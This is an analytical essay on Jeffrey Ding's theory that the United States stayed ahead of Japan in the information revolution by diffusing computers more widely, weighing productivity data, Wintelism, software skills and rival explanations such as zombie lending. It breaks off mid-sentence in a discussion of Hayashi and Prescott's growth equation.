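# Jeffrey Ding on Why Japan Did Not Overtake the United States in the Information Revolution

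## Japan's lead in electronics and the economic overtaking that did not follow

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies change the balance of economic power between states. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he examines how Britain rose in the First Industrial Revolution, how the United States and Germany overtook it in the Second, and how Japan challenged the United States during the information revolution of the late twentieth century. In the 1970s and 1980s, Japanese firms took the lead in memory chips, televisions and other electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to become the world's leading economy, but it never did. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because it used computers across far more of its economy, and that this mattered more than who made the best chips and televisions.

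In his book, Ding studies cases where technology may have driven a country's rise and examines how the new technology produced leadership in productivity. He said in an interview with ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that the book is not a general account of why countries become great powers.

### Two theories of how technology makes an economy the leader

A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry built on a recent technological breakthrough. Examples are cotton textiles in eighteenth-century Britain, cars in the early twentieth century, and semiconductors (computer chips and related devices) in the 1970s and 1980s. A general-purpose technology, or GPT (unrelated to the chatbot), keeps improving, has uses in most industries and prompts further inventions in them. Electricity and the computer are the standard examples. GPT diffusion is the spread of such a technology into everyday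 use across many industries.

Leading sectors and general-purpose technologies (GPTs) overlap, because the same inventions often belong to both. Langlois's *Computers and Semiconductors* attributes the fast progress of both industries to GPTs, including the microprocessor and the method of building circuits in layers on flat silicon. Ding's candidate leading sectors are three industries, namely computers, consumer electronics and semiconductors. His candidate GPT is "computerization", the process by which computers take over tasks such as storing and managing information in any industry. Consumer electronics shows the difference best, because the industry was large and grew fast, but better video recorders did little for banks or steel mills.

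An economic power transition occurs when one great power replaces another as the leading economy by sustaining faster productivity growth. The usual measure of productivity is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. Economists calculate TFP growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. Suppose capital earns a third of national income and labour two thirds. If output grows by 4 percent in a year while capital grows by 6 percent and hours worked by 1.5 percent, then capital accounts for 2 points of the growth, labour for 1, and the remaining point is TFP growth. That remainder includes the effects of better technology and organization, but also any other change in output not explained by the amount of capital and labour, such as the fall when factories stand half idle in a slump.

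The older theory holds that the country that dominates the leading sectors becomes the leading power. Robert Gilpin, a scholar of international political economy, argued along these lines. The fullest statement is Modelski and Thompson's *Leading Sectors and World Powers*, which links surges of innovation to global wars and to the rise and fall of leading states. Thompson restated the steps in a later essay, *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications*. Radical innovations cluster in one country at one time. The pioneers earn large profits while they have few rivals, and the national economy grows with them. Those profits pay for naval and other long-range forces and make the country a major lender to the rest of the world. After some decades the technology becomes routine, other countries learn it, and the advantage fades.

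Ding's alternative, GPT diffusion theory, differs on three points.

| | Leading-sector theory | GPT diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while the new industry is growing fastest | Decades later, once firms have reorganized around the technology |
| What gives a country its advantage | Inventing first and holding the world market | Adopting the technology more widely than rivals do |
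| How many industries gain | A few | Many, including industries that produce no technology themselves |

The contrast is a little sharper in the table than in the older writings. In *Long waves, technological innovation, and relative decline*, Thompson (1990) saw no conflict between his approach and that of economists who stress the spread of innovations to other industries, so long as readers remembered that his sector figures were only indicators. In his later essay, innovations also spread through the pioneer's own economy before they reach other countries. He and Modelski assumed that the pioneer would spread them best. Ding denies this, and Japan is his main evidence.

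### Why Japan looked like the next leader

By 1977, Japan made more than half of the world's colour televisions. Japanese firms also came to hold 76 percent of the world market for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data and one of the chip industry's largest product lines. A working group of US government agencies estimated that the United States lost its lead to Japan in more than three quarters of the critical semiconductor technologies between 1980 and 1987. Across electronics generally, American firms lost world market share in 35 of 37 product categories from 1984 to 1990.

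Japan also gained on the United States in computers, which had been an American stronghold. The United States had a surplus with Japan in computer trade in 1980 but a deficit of $6 billion by 1988. In 1990 Japan's share of world computer production passed the American share.

Thompson set these trends in a much longer history by compiling growth rates of production in leading sectors for the major economies from 1760 onwards. Britain's rate peaked in the 1830s and flattened between 1860 and 1890, when the United States and Germany grew faster in these industries and later overtook Britain. From 1960, Japan's rate similarly exceeded that of the United States, and Thompson named Japan as the main competitor for world leadership.

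That comparison deserves caution, even as a record of what the theory implied at the time. Ding presents it as covering the years to 1990, but Thompson's series stops in 1985. Thompson also left aircraft production out of his averages, because the figures fluctuated and the United States still made so large a share of the total. This removed a new industry in which America was far ahead. And a country that starts from little will show high growth rates long before it holds a dominant share of any industry.

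*Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz's (2024) review of Ding's book, describes policymakers in Washington as deeply afraid that Japan would overtake the United States. Clyde Prestowitz, a former US trade negotiator, called Japan the "undisputed world economic champion" in a best-selling book. In 1990 the US Department of Commerce examined twelve emerging technologies, including supercomputers and digital imaging, and projected that the United States would trail Japan in most of them before 2000. The MIT Commission on Industrial Productivity drew on 550 interviews and visits to more than 200 companies for its 1989 report *Made in America*, which found American firms losing ground to Japan in eight manufacturing industries. The commission warned, in a passage quoted in *America's Industrial Resurgence* in Issues in Science and Technology, that if the trend continued, "sooner or later the American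 standard of living must pay the penalty."

The MIT commission thought Americans were still inventing, but complained that American industry failed to turn good research into commercial advantage. So at least some of the pessimists already knew that invention was not enough. If Ding is right, their mistake was to judge commercial success by manufacturers' market shares.

### The record of output and productivity

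Japan narrowed its economic gap with the United States until about 1990, then fell back. Its GDP per head had reached 81 percent of the American level by 1990 but was down to 73 percent by 2007. Its total factor productivity (TFP) rose from about half the American level in 1955 to within 5 percent of it in 1991, then dropped to 83 percent of it by 2009. Japanese TFP growth slowed abruptly, from 2.4 percent a year between 1983 and 1991 to 0.2 percent a year in the 1990s, the "lost decade". Japan also lagged in manufacturing, its supposed strength, where output per hour grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, against 6.1 percent in the United States.

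Ding has since used a different figure for the peak. In a reply published in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews and replies (Drezner, Wei and colleagues 2025), he put Japan's GDP per head in the early 1990s at around 85 percent of the American level and its total GDP at 71 percent. The change from 81 to 85 percent makes no difference to the argument, since both fall well short of parity. But the 71 percent is hard to reconcile with the 85 percent, because Japan had about half the population of the United States, as Ding notes in the same reply. At 85 percent of American income per head, Japan's economy would have been a little over 40 percent the size of the American one. To reach 71 percent, it would have needed an income per head some 40 percent above the American level.

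The two figures must therefore use different measures. The 71 percent figure is consistent with converting yen into dollars at the market exchange rate, which was exceptionally favourable to Japan in the mid-1990s, while the 85 percent figure is consistent with a conversion that allows for Japan's higher prices. At market exchange rates, Japan did overtake the United States in income per head for some years. This does not vindicate the forecasts, because a strong yen raises the dollar value of a Japanese worker's output without increasing the output itself, and Ding's question concerns productivity. But the claim that Japan never overtook the United States is true only of price-adjusted figures, and his 71 percent figure should not be used alongside them.

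The TFP comparison has a smaller weakness in its choice of years. In 1991 Japan was at the end of a boom and its factories were busy. In 2009, during the worst of the global financial crisis, Japanese output fell about twice as steeply as American output. Idle capacity lowers measured TFP, so both dates make the decline look larger than the underlying change. Idle capacity during the banking crisis of the 1990s may also explain some of the drop from 2.4 to 0.2 percent a year. Even a generous correction would leave Japan below the American level throughout, though, and TFP is not the only series that shows the turn.

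Other data also show that Japan did not overtake the United States. Angus Maddison's historical estimates, which Thompson reprints in *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications*, put Japanese GDP per head in 2001 at 77 percent of the average for the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. World Bank figures that the political scientist David Kang cites in his contribution to Drezner and colleagues show the Japanese economy growing by only 0.97 percent a year from 1990 to 2019, so no late recovery changed the result. One of Ding's supporting figures needs amending. He writes that the American share of world manufacturing held at 20 percent until 2010, while Japan's fell from nearly 20 percent to about 10. In the World Bank series that Thompson uses, the American share rose from 23.5 percent in 1991 to 26.6 in 2000 and then dropped to 17.6 by 2010.

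Kang objects to the comparison itself, arguing that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because it had too few people. With a third of the US population, he says, Japan would have needed three times the income per head to match total US output. Japan's population was actually nearer half that of the United States, so twice the income would have been enough. Ding answers that he is comparing productivity among states that already count as great powers, and that Japan ranked among the top six in a measure combining economic size with efficiency. This is a fair answer on his own definition, since a country can lead in productivity without having the largest economy. It is a weaker answer to people who feared Japan as a rival for world power, which was also Modelski and Thompson's subject. Their theory includes navies, credit and global wars, and Ding tests only its economic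 part.

Ding infers from this record only that dominating leading sectors was not enough to make a country the leading economy, since Japan dominated them and did not become the leader. The reasoning is valid and needs no theory of what would have been enough, but it depends on the premise that Japan really did dominate those sectors.

The leading-sector theory is easier to defend on this point than Ding allows. The best defence starts from how narrow Japan's lead was compared with the American lead in motor vehicles during the United States' rise. American firms made at least 95 percent of the world's motor vehicles in 1914, according to Thompson, and more than half of them until 1958. Japan's 76 percent was a share of only one kind of chip, and American firms were well ahead in other parts of the same industry.

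### Wintelism

The defence is that although Japan won in televisions and memory chips, by the 1990s the decisive leading sector had become software and chip design, where the United States led. Borrus and Zysman (1997), in *Globalization With Borders*, described this change as a shift in competition from assembling the final product to setting the technical standards that everyone else's products have to meet. They named it "Wintelism", after Microsoft's Windows and the chip maker Intel.

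Hart and Kim (2002), in *Explaining the Resurgence of U.S. Competitiveness*, describe how this worked in the personal computer industry. Firms such as IBM had made the parts, the software and the finished machine for their large mainframe computers. A personal computer is modular. The rules for how its parts connect are public, so any firm can make a disk drive or a screen that fits, and assemblers buy each part wherever it is cheapest. Most parts therefore earn their makers little. The exceptions are the operating system and the microprocessor, the chip that carries out the computer's instructions. Programs written for one combination of the two will not run on another without changes. Buyers want the combination with the most programs, programmers write for the combination with the most buyers, and whoever owns it can collect money from the whole industry. Hart and Kim call such standards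 "open but owned".

Kim and Hart report in a chapter of *Information Technologies and Global Politics*, edited by Rosenau and Singh (2002), that about 90 percent of personal computers followed the design IBM introduced in 1981, with Microsoft's operating system and Intel's type of processor. They also report that Intel became the world's largest semiconductor manufacturer in 1992. Intel held 73 percent of the market for 32-bit microprocessors, then the most advanced kind, compared with 1.1 percent for NEC, one of Japan's electronics giants.

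Japan's large corporate groups were also better suited to hardware than to software. They excelled at making a known product steadily better and cheaper, an approach that works for memory chips. Software development depends on trial and error, small teams and constant exchange with users. Japanese firms tried to build "software factories" with standardized components and statistical quality control, but the attempt failed. Kim (2002), in *Hardware Institutions for Software Technologies*, points out that Japan applied much the same policies and institutions to both fields, with great success in hardware and very little in software.

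Together, these points give a leading-sector account of the American recovery. Kim and Hart (2001), in *Technological Capacity as Fitness*, attribute the recovery to strength in "new leading sectors", meaning computers and other information industries. Thompson's later chronology is consistent with this. *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications* lists the United States, with a question mark, as the lead economy in information industries, and dates their start-up phase to 1973–2000 and their high-growth phase to 2000–2030. On those dates, the alarm of the 1980s came during the start-up phase, before high growth began.

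The objection that this is hindsight has some force. Thompson picked out Japan in 1990, and a theory can never be wrong if its decisive industry can change after the result is known. But the objection is weaker than it seems, because Microsoft and Intel had been part of the standard design since 1981, and an observer in the late 1980s could have counted microprocessors instead of memory chips. Ding faces a similar objection. Daniel Drezner, in his review for Drezner and colleagues, argues that nobody can say in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose.

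Ding argues that the Wintelism account repeats the old mistake with a new industry, because it equates a large share of the world software market with getting the most out of software. A country can be home to the biggest producers of a general-purpose technology and still gain less from it than a country that merely uses it well. He adds that big producers can even hinder its use. Microsoft and Intel often withheld their plans for future products, which made it harder for other industries, such as carmaking, to design around those products.

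The central point is right, and a rough calculation supports it. Intel's sales of 32-bit microprocessors in 1992 came to $3.18 billion, about a twentieth of one percent of an American economy of more than $6 trillion. Including Microsoft and the rest of the industry would multiply that share several times, but it would still be small. If computers raised the productivity of the whole country, most of the effect had to come through the firms that bought them, and those firms did not need to be American. A bank in Tokyo could buy the same processors and operating system as a bank in Chicago, so the seller's nationality cannot by itself explain why one bank did more with them. Japan's own experience also supports the point, since in 1997, well into the lost decade, Japanese firms made practically all of the world's liquid-crystal display panels while the economy as a whole went on stagnating.

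The point about secretive producers is weaker, because the same two companies also gave programmers one enormous market to write for and let dozens of assemblers compete to sell nearly identical machines. This made computers cheaper and more useful, which presumably helped them spread. Ding does not estimate whether this effect was larger than that of the companies' secrecy.

Ding also treats producing technology and using it as more separate than they were. Langlois traces the recovery of the American chip industry to demand from American microcomputer makers. Kim and Hart stress that software firms learn what to build by trying out early versions on demanding customers. If those customers were mostly American, Microsoft's location in the United States may be one reason American firms learned to use computers early. Because the United States led in both producing and using software, a comparison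 with Japan alone cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

Ding's reply answers the claim that Microsoft's and Intel's market shares kept the United States ahead, though he concedes that many discussions of Wintelism try to explain success in new industries, not the rank of an economy. But it leaves open the possibility that the American lead in software helped computers spread at home. A better test is whether the American productivity gains of the 1990s arose in the industries that made chips and software or in the shops, banks and warehouses that bought them.

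## How computers and software skills spread in the two economies

American companies had been buying computers since the 1950s, but for decades economists could measure hardly any productivity gains from them. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The gains came after 1995, when American output per hour and TFP both grew rapidly for about a decade.

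### Why the gains came late

Part of the delay came from the machines. In the 1960s companies used mainframes for a few large, repetitive jobs, such as printing bank statements and managing airline reservations. According to Langlois, a personal computer costing $3,500 in the early 1980s could do the work of a $10,000 word processor and the bookkeeping of a $100,000 minicomputer. In the 1990s the internet connected these machines and made new kinds of business possible, such as online retail.

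The rest of the delay came from the companies. In an interview for The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding compares the spread of computers to the electrification of factories. Factory owners gained little at first because they replaced the central steam engine with one electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory.

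A shop that buys computers faces a similar choice. Typing the stock list into a computer saves the work of a clerk or two. Linking the tills to the warehouse, so that each sale triggers a new order, saves much more, but the shop must first pay for software, retrain its staff and change how it deals with suppliers, and it doesn't see the benefit until years later.

### Making computers and using them

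Economists distinguish IT-producing industries, which make computers, chips and software, from IT-using industries, such as retail and finance, which use these products heavily. An industry's contribution to national productivity growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own productivity growth. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| Invented economy | Share of the economy | Productivity growth from IT, per year | Contribution to national growth |
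|---|---|---|---|
| IT-producing industries | 3 percent | 15 percent | 0.45 points |
| IT-using industries | 30 percent | 2 percent | 0.6 points |

The small computer industry improves more than seven times as fast as shops and banks but still adds less to the economy. It would have to improve by 20 percent a year to add as much as their modest gain does. A second country with an equally good computer industry, but no gains from computers in its shops and banks, would fall about 6 percent behind in ten years.

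This arithmetic shows only that Ding could be right. A country with an unusually large chip industry could make up for weak adoption of computers elsewhere in its economy, so testing his claim requires evidence from Japan.

### Where Japan fell behind

Ding's direct evidence for how widely computers spread is each country's computer usage rate. The gap between the United States and Japan widened in the 1990s, and South Korea overtook Japan despite having contributed fewer new computer systems. The Korean comparison supports Ding's claim that a country can be better at inventing computers than at using them. However, the usage rate doesn't measure how much useful work people do with computers, and Korean workers were still much less productive than Japanese ones.

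Kyoji Fukao and Tsutomu Miyagawa (2007), in *Productivity in Japan, the US, and the Major EU Economies*, compared productivity by industry, using a database that measures output, labour and capital on common definitions. Japan's TFP growth sped up about as much as America's in the industries that produce IT, but fell far behind in those that use IT intensively. This suggests that the difference between the two countries lay mostly with the users of the technology, as Ding's theory predicts.

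In *Production and Use of ICT*, a 2002 study for the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), Dirk Pilat, Frank Lee and Bart van Ark calculated how much IT-using services, such as retail, finance and business services, added to each country's yearly growth in output per worker. In the United States the contribution rose from about 0.2 percentage points in the first half of the 1990s to over 1.2 in the second half, the largest improvement in the OECD. In Japan it fell from about 0.6 points to under 0.2 over the same period.

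Japan was therefore well ahead on this measure in the early 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with Ding's explanation. He attributes Japan's slow computerization to a chronic shortage of software engineers, which other researchers trace back to the 1970s. A shortage that old should have held back Japanese services in the early 1990s too. Ding could answer that it began to matter only when networks made software much more valuable. That would explain why Japan failed to speed up as America did, but not why it slowed down. Something else must have changed in Japan, and the slump is an obvious candidate. The measure also includes all productivity growth in these services, whether or not computers caused it, so part of the American rise may have come from the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

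Dale Jorgenson and Kazuyuki Motohashi (2005), in *Information Technology and the Japanese Economy*, compared the sources of growth in the two countries from 1975 to 2003. They first adjusted the Japanese data to American definitions, because the two countries' statistics treated software and computer prices differently. Ding cites them on the weakness of Japan's IT-using industries. But in *Contribution by Information Technology to U.S. and Japanese Economies is Equal*, written for a general audience, the two economists argue that IT added as much to growth in Japan as in the United States during the 1990s. They blame the gap in growth on weak demand and falling employment.

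The two readings are compatible because growth accounting assumes that a computer adds about as much to output each year as it costs its owner. If a retailer gains more than that by reorganizing around its computers, the extra gain is counted in the retailer's TFP and not under IT. The contribution of IT can therefore be equal in two countries even if one gets much more out of its computers. Japan did lag in TFP outside the IT industries, where the reorganization gains that Ding stresses would appear. But the effects of bad loans, idle capacity and protected markets would appear there too, so the lag alone does not establish his explanation. His case is stronger if it concerns how well Japanese firms used computers, because the claim that they spent too little on them is hard to reconcile with Motohashi and Jorgenson's figures.

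Other work by Jorgenson complicates the dates. In *The Industry Origins of Japanese Economic Growth*, Jorgenson and Nomura broke down Japanese growth from 1960 to 2000 by industry and found that TFP growth revived after 1995. In a 2007 paper, they found that Japanese TFP had been catching up with the American level for decades but began to fall further behind around 1995. These findings can both be true because American productivity was growing even faster.

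That date fits Ding's argument better than the 1991 peak in the series he uses, because an American acceleration that began in 1995 cannot have caused a Japanese decline that began in 1991. But another result in the 2007 paper does not fit his argument. Arora, Branstetter and Drev report in *Going Soft* that the paper traced the change to both IT-producing and IT-using industries. If so, Japan's IT producers had also lost ground, and the contrast between producers and users in Fukao and Miyagawa's figures is too sharp.

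Japan did get the wider gains eventually. In *Does Information Technology Raise Japan's Productivity?*, Takuji Fueki and Takuji Kawamoto (2009) adjusted TFP for the business cycle so that busier factories would not be mistaken for better technology. They still found faster growth after 2000, which they attributed to IT gains spreading to a broader range of IT-using industries. Ding concludes that Japan was at least five years behind the United States. That delay could plausibly explain some of the gap that opened in the late 1990s, but it less plausibly explains the gap that remained in 2009, after Japanese firms had had most of a decade to catch up.

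### The supply of software engineers

Ding attributes Japan's delay to weaknesses in its GPT skill infrastructure, his term for the education and training systems that widen the supply of engineers able to apply a general-purpose technology (GPT). He considers ordinary engineers more important than great inventors. For example, a few mathematicians discovered zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, but using them for secure data sharing takes many programmers who can follow a standard method.

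Many Americans in the 1980s thought Japan had the advantage in engineers, based on counts that left out programmers, systems analysts and other computer specialists. President Reagan mentioned this supposed advantage in two State of the Union addresses. The number of computer specialists in the United States had roughly doubled between 1970 and 1982.

For the 1990s, Ding relies on Arora and colleagues' estimates of how many new IT workers became available each year. The American inflow was 68 percent larger than the Japanese one in 1995 and nearly three times as large by 2001. Arora and colleagues counted graduates with bachelor's, master's or doctoral degrees in software and hardware subjects in both countries. For the United States, they added foreigners entering computer-related jobs on temporary H-1B visas for skilled workers. Japan has no matching category, so they assumed that half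 of all newly admitted foreign "researchers," "engineers" and staff transferred within a company went into IT. They believe this greatly overstates Japan's intake, so the true gap in foreign workers was probably larger.

The estimates have several weaknesses, some of which Arora and colleagues point out. Many IT graduates take jobs outside IT. The figures count only new entrants, not the whole IT workforce. They also exclude workers trained by their employers, which probably understates Japan's total more than America's, because large Japanese firms relied heavily on in-house training. And a foreign student who took an American degree and then an H-1B visa could appear twice in the American total.

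The most serious problem for Ding's use of the estimates is that they are not adjusted for population. The United States had a little over twice as many people as Japan. Per resident, the American inflow was about a fifth smaller than the Japanese one in 1995, and it moved ahead only later in the decade, reaching roughly 30 percent above Japan's by 2001. So when American productivity began to accelerate, the United States was not yet producing or importing more new IT workers for its size than Japan was. It may still have had more experienced IT workers, which these figures do not measure. But the later surge looks at least partly like a result of the technology boom, as companies that were already expanding recruited programmers abroad and Congress raised the limit on H-1B visas to let them in.

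Immigration also accounts for most of the widening gap. In some of the later years, the United States brought in more IT specialists on these visas than it graduated from all its IT-related degree programmes. Ding counts openness to foreign talent among the American advantages, but a country could copy either the visa policy or the education system without the other.

Arora and colleagues studied innovation by large listed IT companies between 1983 and 2004, not how banks and shops used computers. According to a summary by ITIF (2014), a technology policy think tank in Washington, they found that a given amount of research spending produced 40 percent more IT patents in Japan than in the United States in the 1980s, but 60 percent more in the United States than in Japan in the 1990s. They link the change to software, because new hardware increasingly depended on it and American firms improved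 most in the parts of the industry where it mattered most.

They then asked whether Japanese firms lacked programmers or whether their managers had failed to see that software was important. Software made up 24 percent of the patents that Japanese firms developed in the United States and 6 percent of those they developed in Japan. American firms' share at home was about 17 percent. Managers who undervalued software would presumably have neglected it in their American laboratories too, so Japanese managers evidently knew that it mattered and developed it where they could find programmers.

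This is the best evidence of a real shortage. Firms might also have placed software research in America to be near customers there, but that would not explain why they did so little of it at home. Applying the result to Ding's argument means extending it from companies that make electronics to companies that use computers. That is reasonable, because a bank in Tokyo would have been hiring from the same small pool of programmers as Fujitsu or NEC, but neither Ding nor Arora and colleagues measure how short of programmers the banks and shops were.

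### What the universities did

Ding traces the shortage to the universities. American universities made computer science a separate subject early, which helped turn what experienced programmers knew into material that could be taught in courses. The number of undergraduate computer science degrees they awarded each year more than tripled between 1979 and 1989, as did the number of people with doctorates teaching the subject. Stanford founded its computer science department in 1965, and the University of Tokyo founded its own in 1991. Japan's main computing society revised its model curriculum in 1997 and 2007, each time basing it on an American curriculum from six years earlier.

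Two of these comparisons make the contrast look sharper than it was. The number of American degrees peaked at about 42,000 in 1986 and had fallen to around 25,000 by the mid-1990s, just as the productivity gains arrived. The fall does not refute Ding, because the graduates of the 1980s were still working, but it helps explain why companies needed so many foreign programmers. The University of Tokyo's science faculty had had a separate information science department since the 1970s, so the delay there was shorter than 26 years on a looser definition of computer science.

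Ding blames central control for the slow spread of software skills in Japan. The education ministry supervised what universities taught and limited their ties with industry, and rivalry between ministries kept universities from finding money elsewhere. The budget for university facilities was the same in 1992 as in 1975, because the government put additional funds into separate research centres. In his interview with The New Bazaar, Ding contrasts Japan's universities with American ones, which set their own courses and could adapt them to local employers.

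Central funding cannot have been the whole problem, though, because the US Department of Defense paid for leading centres of computer science from the 1960s onwards, and their expertise spread to other universities and to companies. The difference seems to be that American universities could copy those centres without a ministry's permission. This reading is reasonable, but Ding supports it with examples and does not show how much faster Japan would have trained programmers under a freer system.

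A comparison of two countries cannot separate the effect of training from the other differences between them. Ding therefore adds a statistical test across many countries in the sixth chapter of his book, and reports that countries with stronger training in software engineering also tended to use computers more widely. This makes it less likely that the link between skills and computer use is peculiar to the United States and Japan. It does not establish which came first, since wide computer use also gives a country reason to train more programmers. The test also does not cover the later step in Ding's argument, from using more computers to leading the world in productivity.

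### Japan's automated factories

Japan's factories automated widely, which is evidence against the view that the country was slow to adopt new technology. By the end of the 1980s Japan had more than half of the world's industrial robots. It also led in numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions and by then usually had a small computer built in. Ramchandran Jaikumar (1986), in *Postindustrial Manufacturing*, reported that these computer-controlled machines made up 55 percent of the machine tools installed in Japan over the previous five years, against 18 percent in the United States. More than two thirds of the Japanese ones went to small and medium-sized companies, so adoption was not limited to a few giants like Toyota.

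Japanese manufacturers also used computer-controlled machines better than American manufacturers did. Jaikumar studied 95 flexible manufacturing systems, in which several of these machines work together and can switch from one product to another. The average American system made 10 different parts, while the average Japanese one made 93. American managers ran the flexible equipment much as they had run the old kind, the same mistake the first owners of electric motors had made.

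Ding could reply that robots are not computerization, which he defines by tasks such as storing and managing information. A count of computers in use would miss a lathe with a microprocessor inside it. But this reply would be hard to reconcile with the rest of his work. He credits America's rise in the Second Industrial Revolution to its success in spreading machine tools across many industries, so the spread of machine tools in Japan should also count as diffusion.

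Japan was quick to adopt computers that controlled machines but slow to adopt software that handled information, especially in services. This pattern fits the industry studies and Ding's description of Japan as a country where world-class industries existed alongside backward ones. Manufacturing was only about a quarter of the Japanese economy, so even excellent factories could not compensate for stagnant shops and offices. The pattern does not support the general claim that Japan was good at inventing and poor at adopting. In factory automation the reverse was closer to the truth, because Americans had developed both the industrial robot and numerical control.

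Jaikumar's findings on training support Ding's emphasis on ordinary engineers, but not his emphasis on universities. In the Japanese companies he studied, engineers with degrees made up more than 40 percent of the workforce, and all of them had trained on computer-controlled machines. In the American companies, 8 percent of workers were engineers, and fewer than a quarter of workers had such training. Japan's centrally controlled universities had evidently produced enough engineers for these manufacturers, which taught them the rest. Japanese banks and retailers could in principle have trained programmers the same way, so a late start in university computer science does not by itself explain why they trained too few.

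## Other explanations of Japan's stagnation and what one case can prove

Even if a lack of programmers slowed computerization in Japan, something else may have kept Japan from overtaking the United States. Ding makes a fairly modest claim about the case, treating Japan as a "deviant case", in which a theory's conditions were present but the result it predicts did not follow. If Japan did take over the leading sectors, its failure to overtake the United States counts against leading-sector theory, whatever caused it.

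The case is much weaker evidence for Ding's own theory. Japan did not adopt computers more widely than the United States, so GPT diffusion theory gave no reason to expect Japan to overtake it. But many other theories also fit this outcome. For example, Japan lacked sound banks and a growing workforce, so the outcome also fits the theory that a rising power needs either of these. Ding accepts this and says the case gives his theory only muted support.

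Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen see the case as stronger evidence. In their review for Drezner and colleagues, they write that it offers "strong support for the diffusion mechanism over the leading-sector mechanism". They argue that the two theories can be hard to tell apart because a country with an early monopoly in a new technology may also spread it most widely. Japan had the dominant industries without the wide diffusion, which is a good reason to prefer Ding's theory to the older one but doesn't rule out a third explanation.

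The details of the case could support Ding more strongly than the outcome alone. If he is right, the gap between the two countries should have opened mainly in industries that use computers and after 1995. This pattern would be weaker evidence for his explanation if rival explanations predict it too.

### Military spending and national institutions

Ding tests two rival explanations from political science. The first, from Mark Zachary Taylor, is that foreign military threats push states to innovate. But Taylor counts both Japan and the United States as threatened and successful, so his argument cannot explain why they diverged. A narrower version attributes American success to military spending. The US Army paid for ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, whose first program simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb. The armed forces remained the main funders of computing breakthroughs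 through the 1950s.

Ding replies that what matters is the period when a technology spreads, and that by 1960 the American industry depended much less on the military. In 1955, demand for Bell's transistors from just two telephone networks was nearly ten times that from all military projects. His date is too early for integrated circuits, since missile and space programmes bought nearly all the American ones in 1962 and about half in 1966. But his argument also holds for a later date, because military orders were a small part of the chip market by the 1980s, when Japan took over memory chips, and by the 1990s, when computers transformed American shops and offices. Defence money had a more lasting effect through research and training, because it paid for early computer science centres and for the network that grew into the internet. Part of what Ding counts as America's GPT skill infrastructure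 therefore began as defence policy.

The other competing explanation is the "varieties of capitalism" approach of Peter Hall and David Soskice. In liberal market economies such as the United States, workers learn general skills that they can take from one industry to another. In coordinated market economies such as Germany and Japan, companies train workers for a particular industry. General skills are supposed to favour radical innovation, while industry-specific skills are supposed to favour steady improvement, which would explain why Japan did badly in software.

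Hall and Soskice supported this with four years of patent data from Germany and the United States. Ding cites a larger study by Taylor that covered 36 years and all the countries in both groups. Taylor weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, as a sign of how radical they were, and Japan ranked second to the United States. This shows that Japan produced many important inventions. But Japan had the world's second-largest economy for most of the period, so second place in a count of patents is roughly what one would expect from its size.

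A bigger problem with this reply is that it concerns invention, while Ding's own theory holds that adoption matters more. The same Japanese institutions could have slowed adoption. Fukao, Ikeuchi and colleagues (2015), in *Why Was Japan Left Behind in the ICT Revolution?*, point out that Japanese companies found it hard to lay off staff and so hesitated to outsource their data processing. Japan's market for outsourced business services was worth 663 billion yen in 2012, against 12 trillion yen in the United States. In a survey they cite, 16 percent of engineering graduates from two leading Tokyo universities had ever changed jobs, compared with 70 percent of those from MIT.

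An engineer who spends a whole career at one electronics company never takes their knowledge to a retailer. This could explain why Japanese manufacturers had enough engineers while banks and shops lacked programmers. The explanation supports Ding's view that a lack of skills held Japan back, but attributes the shortage more to the labour market and less to the universities.

### The crash and the banks

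Economists usually start with the crash in share and land prices, which Ding's chapter barely discusses. Japanese share prices fell by about 60 percent within three years of their 1989 peak. Commercial land lost about half its value in the ten years after 1992. Companies had borrowed against land and shares, so many could no longer repay their banks.

Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, describe how the banks then kept lending to insolvent companies, which the economists call "zombies". A bank that called in a bad loan had to record the loss, which could push its capital below the international minimum. If it eased the terms instead, it usually had to set aside at most 15 percent of the loan's value rather than 70 percent.

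Banks do not announce such subsidies, so Caballero and colleagues inferred them from interest payments. They calculated the lowest interest each listed nonfinancial company could plausibly have paid, using the rates banks charged their best customers and the lowest rate on any recent convertible bond. They classified companies that paid less than this as zombies. By the early 2000s, about 30 percent of the companies were zombies, though they held only about 15 percent of the assets.

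Zombies also hurt their healthy competitors by holding on to workers and continuing to sell at low prices. Competitors faced higher wages and smaller profits, so they had less reason to expand. Caballero and colleagues estimated that investment was 4 to 36 percent lower each year, depending on the industry, than it would have been if zombies had stayed as rare as before. The estimate may be too high, because an industry with poor prospects would have both more failing companies and less investment by the healthy ones.

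This is a serious rival to Ding's account because it predicts much the same pattern. A healthy retailer that cuts investment will probably buy fewer computers. Several earlier studies found that banks lent more to weak industries such as real estate and construction than to stronger ones such as manufacturing. The damage should therefore have been worst outside manufacturing, which is also where Japan was slowest to adopt computers. The dates fit too, since zombie firms were fairly rare in the early 1990s and became common later in the decade.

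### Slower productivity growth and shorter hours

Hayashi and Prescott (2002), in *The 1990s in Japan*, deny that the financial system was the problem. They found that even as bank lending collapsed, companies large and small could pay for their investments with their own earnings and financial assets they had built up during the boom. This conflicts with Caballero and colleagues' argument less than it seems to, because a healthy company may have the money to expand but see no reason to if zombie companies make the market less profitable.

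Hayashi and Prescott put the slump down to slow productivity growth. They start from a standard equation in which output Y depends on TFP (A), capital (K), hours per worker (h) and the number of workers (E). The letter θ stands for capital's share of income, a little over a third, and N for the number of people aged 20 to 69. Output per person of that age is then

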